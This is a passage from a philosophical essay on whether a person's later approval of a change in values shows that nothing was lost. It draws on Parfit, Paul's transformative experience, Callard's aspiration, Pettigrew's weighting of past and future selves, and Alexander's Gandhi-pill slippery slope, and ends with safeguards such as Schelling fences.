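The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than anyone else, and 95% of those asked said they used this doctrine to cope with the thought of death. Yet they were the most afraid of self-annihilation and the least willing to give up the medicine. When thirty Buddhist scholars were asked how a good Buddhist ought to answer the questions about self-annihilation, their answers averaged only 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death, however, differed significantly only from that of the Hindus.

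Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still have a strong sense of being the same person throughout this life, because they remember their past experiences as their own. The doctrine may have weakened only their belief that the same self continues into another life. Death would then threaten the one self they still feel they have. This explanation is consistent with the monastics believing in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, since someone can expect a rebirth without expecting to be the person reborn.

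The results count against the idea that fear automatically fades once someone sincerely rejects the belief behind it. But they don't show that denying the self makes people more afraid. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese Buddhists also tended to deny a core self, and they were about as afraid as Hindus and Americans. Nobody randomly assigned people to monasteries, so people already afraid of annihilation may have been more likely to join one. In the medicine task, some monastics may have thought they could do more good with six months than a stranger could with five years.

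Buddhist philosophers explain this by distinguishing a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can dislodge. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study did not test whether meditation works. *Embracing change*, a study of long-term users of the psychedelic drink ayahuasca, cites evidence that mindfulness training reduces explicit fear of death. But people may report less fear while their automatic reactions stay the same. A study by other researchers, *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, found that these users still show a brain response that the researchers interpret as a sign of treating death as something that happens only to others.

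Suppose one of the monastics adopted a decision procedure based only on his stated beliefs. If he accepted the traditional argument that people without a lasting self have no reason to put themselves first, he would give the medicine to a stranger who could gain five years from it, though he might be terrified as he did so. Watson could say that this fear isn't one of the monastic's values, just as a recoil from divorce isn't a value of someone who no longer thinks divorce is wrong. But by Arpaly's signs of caring, the monastic still cares a great deal about staying alive. To know what he would be giving up, he has to consider his fear as well as his stated beliefs.

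## Whether later approval shows that nothing was lost

Parfit was glad that he had come to care less about his own death, but it is hard to know how much his gladness proves. The same doubt arises if the promise-keeper follows the trust rule for ten years and is content with the result. She may have cleared up a confusion about what she owed her dead friend, or she may have lost some of her loyalty, and with it the feelings that would have made her object.

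### Judging a change by the values it leaves

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, doubts that people can settle such questions by looking back. He suggests that before contraception, people seemed to value having children and enjoying sex as a bundle, and that contraception let them enjoy sex without having children. Most people now think this preserved what they really cared about, but some strongly disagree, and people surveyed beforehand would have given mixed answers. Armstrong thinks that people keep something through such changes, but that they have "retrospectively designated" whatever they kept as their true values.

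If he is right, people will usually approve of a change whether or not it was faithful, so their approval is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise-keeper thinks it equally likely that she kept her loyalty and that she lost some of it. She would have a 95% chance of being content if she had kept it, and an 85% chance if she had lost some. The probability that she kept it, given that she is content, is then

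0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53,

which is barely more than the 0.50 she started with. Discontent would have told her more. It has a 15% chance if she lost something and a 5% chance if she didn't, so it would raise the probability of a loss to 0.75.

Later approval is better evidence that nothing was lost when the person still has other values that could have led her to object. If the promise-keeper has lost some loyalty but none of her honesty, she may be troubled to remember telling her friend's family that she would go. Her approval is weakest as evidence when the change has also weakened whatever would have made her object.

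### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a change of this kind. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered the same sum to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving some lives. Then he gets the same offer again.

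In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the original Gandhi might sensibly decide to take five pills and stop. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance, and he is less worried about falling to 90%. Suppose that each Gandhi accepts a successor up to five percentage points less reluctant than himself. If *r* is his present reluctance and *s* is the reluctance he would end up with, he agrees whenever

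*r* − *s* ≤ 5.

Each five-point fall, from 100 to 95, then to 90, and so on, passes this test. After twenty of them, Gandhi has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left, although the original Gandhi would have rejected anything below 95.

Every Gandhi, including the last, is content, and each approved of the next. Asking the previous self as well as the present one would therefore not have helped, because approval of each step does not imply approval of the overall change.

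The slide depends on Gandhi's tolerance staying the same. If his tolerance halved each time, he would accept falls of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 10, so he would never drop below 90. But he seems unlikely to guard his pacifism more carefully as he comes to care less about it.

Alexander compares this to planning to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, at 12:10 he wants another ten, and he is still playing at sunrise. He will at least be miserable at work the next day, so he can tell that something went wrong. Gandhi would have no such sign. The promise-keeper could resemble either of them. She might first excuse herself from a promise to a dead man, then from promises to friends abroad who would never find out, and then from promises to friends who would forgive her. Each exception would seem small to her once she had made the previous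 one.

### Becoming a vampire

Gandhi knows what each pill will do to him, but the philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in people who cannot know how a change will affect them. *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on transformative experience, begins with an imaginary case in which you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that life now has a new meaning, but they cannot explain why to a human. Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely only on what they say, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

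Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if it deeply changes what a person's life is like. Paul thinks having a first child is often both, and so is getting a cochlear implant for someone deaf since birth.

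People usually make big decisions by imagining what each option would be like and choosing the one they prefer. They can't do that in these cases, because they can't assign a value to an outcome they can't imagine. They could rely on statistics about how people in general respond, but Paul finds this unsatisfying because each person wants to know what the outcome would be like for them. She recommends that people choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

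The vampires all approve of having changed, but their approval proves little about whether they lost anything. It is some evidence, because they remember being human and a person still can't compare the two lives at all, though they judge those memories by a vampire's tastes. Paul advises choosing according to whether one wants to find out who one will become. This is more useful for deciding whether to change than for checking whether values survived the change, because someone who chooses for that reason has already accepted that she may lose some of hers.

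Adopting a rule about promises is a much smaller change. The promise-keeper can talk to people who follow the trust rule and understand most of what they tell her. But she may be unable to imagine how the ashes will seem to her after she has lived as they do for ten years.

### Reaching for a value only partly grasped

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people seldom change as suddenly as the vampires do. According to Thomason's *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, accounts like Paul's assume that a person decides to be changed and the transformation then unfolds by itself. Callard rejects this assumption. Thomason explains that future parents fantasize about parenthood, try to learn about it and spend time watching children. Their decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process.

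Callard calls this process aspiration. An aspirant works to care about something new that she only partly understands so far. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) describes Callard's example of two students in a music class. Both want a good grade, and the first would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. The second also wants to love music for its own sake. She doesn't yet, so she has to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, and she cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to gain. But she would refuse any shortcut to the grade that did nothing for her appreciation.

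Callard calls this student's reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she does not fully have. It appeals partly to her present desire for a grade and partly reflects the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that nobody could derive such a reason from the student's present desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. If Callard is right, theories that extrapolate what people should want from their current desires will miss some good reasons for changing.

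Katsafanas doubts that aspirants need a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outside and clearing his mind. He trained himself to enjoy running and eventually loved it for its own sake. Ordinary desires gave him enough reason to run at every stage, though the desires changed. Similarly, the music student can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand why. Another reviewer, in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants have no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it.

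Whichever account of her reasons is correct, the student's later approval is stronger evidence than the vampires'. Before she changed, she was already trying to get roughly what she later had, so her earlier self would recognize the result as a success. She could also have given up if the music had disappointed her.

But aspiring to new values does not protect the ones a person already has. The promise-keeper might admire a colleague who never feels burdened by the dead, and work for years to become more like him. If she succeeds, she will have the value she aspired to, but she may have lost her loyalty. Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants always have models who already hold the value. Models can help a person see what she would gain, but a colleague who never had her loyalty can't tell her what losing it would be like.

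### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way for people to make decisions when their values may change. He spent more than ten years unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of selves that exist at different times. The present self decides for the group, much as a chief executive does for a company. It uses its own beliefs about the facts, but scores each outcome by a weighted average of the values that the past, present and future selves give that outcome.

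One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But studies suggest that police training makes people value conformity more, so she would probably come to like it. The table uses his numbers.

| Self | Value of a police career | Value of a conservation career |
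|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 6 |
| Present | 2 | 6 |
| Future, after choosing that career | 18 | 6 |

Let *a* be the weight she gives her future self, with the other two sharing the rest. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights are. Police work scores

2(1 − *a*) + 18*a* = 2 + 16*a*,

which is more than 6 only if *a* is greater than 1/4. If she weights all three selves equally, police work wins with about 7.3. If she gives her future self a weight of 1/5, it loses with 5.2.

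Pettigrew warns that equal weights reward people for bending their values to fit their circumstances. Suppose that living under oppression is worth 2 to someone's past and present selves, but 18 to a future self who has learned to value it, while a freer society that she could help bring about is worth 6 to each of them. The arithmetic is the same as Aneri's, so equal weights imply that she should learn to value oppression. Pettigrew finds this intolerable and proposes giving less weight to selves whose values on the matters the decision affects are further from those of the present self.

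This is a good reason for the promise-keeper to discount the contentment she expects to feel in ten years. But it applies whether or not her present values deserve protection. Someone who had grown up approving of slavery would also have to discount the later self who saw that it was wrong. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. That might help, but the person would need to know which values are impermissible.

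The method also requires a very detailed description of the outcomes. In another example, Pettigrew weighs adopting a girl, Sophie, against remaining childless. Adoption wins 2 to 1 if he describes it only as becoming Sophie's parent. If he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, it loses 0 to 1, because his future selves' preferences would shift as they learned more about her. He recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves would ever care about. The promise-keeper would struggle to do this if, as McDowell argues, nobody can fully state what some intuitions respond to.

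Pettigrew's theory is mainly about which option to choose, and a good choice may still involve a loss. If Aneri gives her future self a weight of 0.3, police work scores 6.8 and she should take it, but she will still care less about self-direction afterwards.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often argue for a choice by predicting that they will be glad they made it. Pettigrew discusses Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and will prefer having had them to having had any other. She can correctly predict that she will be glad she didn't wait, yet she should clearly wait.

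Pettigrew finds two mistakes in her reasoning. She ignores her present preference for waiting to have a child, which settles the matter because she would be equally glad of either child. She also asks which of two outcomes a single future self would prefer, which is irrelevant. On his theory, she should compare how much each possible future self would value the outcome that self got.

He illustrates the second mistake with a choice between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. In invented numbers, a reader of the bleak novel would value having read it at 2 and would have valued the cheerful one at 1. A reader of the cheerful novel would value it at 8 and would have valued the bleak one at 5. Either reader is glad of her choice, but if she has no preference beforehand, the cheerful novel is the better option because she would value having read it at 8, compared with 2 for the bleak one.

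Regret can mislead people too. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish that she had. She would regret writing the book because she had gained a better eye for literature. So if the promise-keeper becomes unhappy with the trust rule, she should find out why before she concludes that she has lost a value.

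### Learning, manipulation and forgetting

Suppose that in ten years the promise-keeper no longer thinks she owes her friend the trip. This could happen in several ways:

- She found a letter in which he told his brother that any lake would do, and scattered the ashes nearby.
- A friend argued that nobody can wrong the dead, and after a year of thinking about it she agreed.
- Her husband wanted her weekends free and mocked the promise until she was ashamed to mention it.
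- She put the urn in a cupboard and gradually forgot about it.

She might be equally content in all four cases, so we can't use her contentment to tell them apart. The letter changed what she had to do to be loyal but left her loyalty intact, and she would have gone to the distant lake if the letter had included a firm request to do so. The argument may have corrected an error or removed a value, but she can at least recheck it and change her mind if she finds a flaw. The mockery had nothing to do with whether the promise mattered, and it might have worked equally well against a promise to her own child. Forgetting also gave her no reason to care less, although in that case nobody wronged her.

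In the last two cases, she could apply Korsgaard's test by learning what had happened and seeing what she then endorsed. If her concern comes back when someone reminds her of the evening she made the promise, she had only forgotten it. If it doesn't, she still can't be sure that the concern was never worth having.

One proposal is that a change is legitimate if the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it. This separates the music student from someone whom a sect has drugged and bullied into loving the same music, without requiring anyone to decide whether loving music is good. But it is too lenient in Gandhi's case. He chooses every pill and could stop at any time, so his change counts as legitimate, even though each pill weakens his wish to stop. A better version would also take into account whether the process weakens the concerns that might lead the person to object to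 it.

The proposal can also be too strict. Parents cannot undo the birth of a child who has changed them, and children do not choose the upbringing that makes them kind, but few people would call these changes illegitimate. Other cases are less clear. The academic who came to care about her ratings more than her students was free to ignore the ratings, and nobody lied to her. But with each year that her department rewarded high scores, she became less likely to want to ignore them.

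A legitimate change can still be a loss. If the argument about the dead contained a subtle mistake, the promise-keeper was wrong to give up part of her loyalty, even though she did so freely and after careful thought.

### What safeguards can detect

A person who knows this might change in small, reversible steps. The promise-keeper could try the trust rule for a month on minor promises before using it on serious ones. This would expose problems that appear quickly, while she still has the values she needs to notice them. But it would do little against a gradual slide. Gandhi took the smallest steps available, and even with an antidote, he would have wanted to take it less after each step.

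Small steps are safer if the promise-keeper compares each one with where she began. If Gandhi asks after every five pills whether he is much worse than last time, he will be reassured twenty times. If he asks instead whether he is more than five points below where he started, the sixth pill fails that test. To make this comparison, the promise-keeper would need to write down, before she starts, what she cares about and which changes she would regard as a loss.

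She would also need some reason to obey the record later. Alexander recommends a Schelling fence, an arbitrary limit that a person chooses in advance and commits to keeping. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He would then collect five million dollars and keep 95% of his pacifism, even though after the fifth pill he would be eager to move the limit.

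Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who signs a document giving the estates he will inherit to the peasants who farm them. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise, because the older man is in an important sense no longer the person she made it to.

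A restriction of this kind works even when the later self is content, but it blocks improvements as effectively as losses. If Huck had bound himself before his journey to report any runaway slave, he would have protected his worst principles from what he learned on the raft. The promise-keeper has more reason to protect values she is sure of, such as not betraying a living friend, than her views about the dead.

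Another safeguard is to require the approval of both the earlier and the later self. Their weaknesses are different, so one may catch a mistake that the other misses. To continue with the invented numbers, suppose the earlier self, on hearing the full story, would approve of 70% of faithful changes and 30% of unfaithful ones. If the two selves' errors are independent, the approval of both raises the probability that the promise-keeper kept her loyalty to

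(0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.3) ≈ 0.72,

compared with 0.53 from the later self's approval alone.

This test would catch the Gandhi case, as long as his original self judges the final result. It would also catch Deborah's argument, because her present self objects. It would miss the loss of a value that neither self could put into words, since neither would notice the loss. When the selves disagree, the test doesn't show which to believe, and any rule for deciding runs into the circularity that Carlsmith describes.

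The promise-keeper can look for unstated values by treating her old reactions as warnings. She follows the trust rule, but whenever doing so gives her a pang, she stops to work out what it might be about before deciding whether to act on it. Some pangs will be false alarms, like the guilt about divorce in Watson's example, so she does not have to act on every one.

This works only while she still has the reactions, and following the rule may dull them. A pang in the tenth year would be worth taking seriously because it would have survived long neglect. She could learn much less from feeling no pang, since she would feel none whether the rule had accounted for her loyalty or worn it away. She could learn more by occasionally breaking the rule, keeping a promise it would let her drop and noticing whether keeping it still matters to her.
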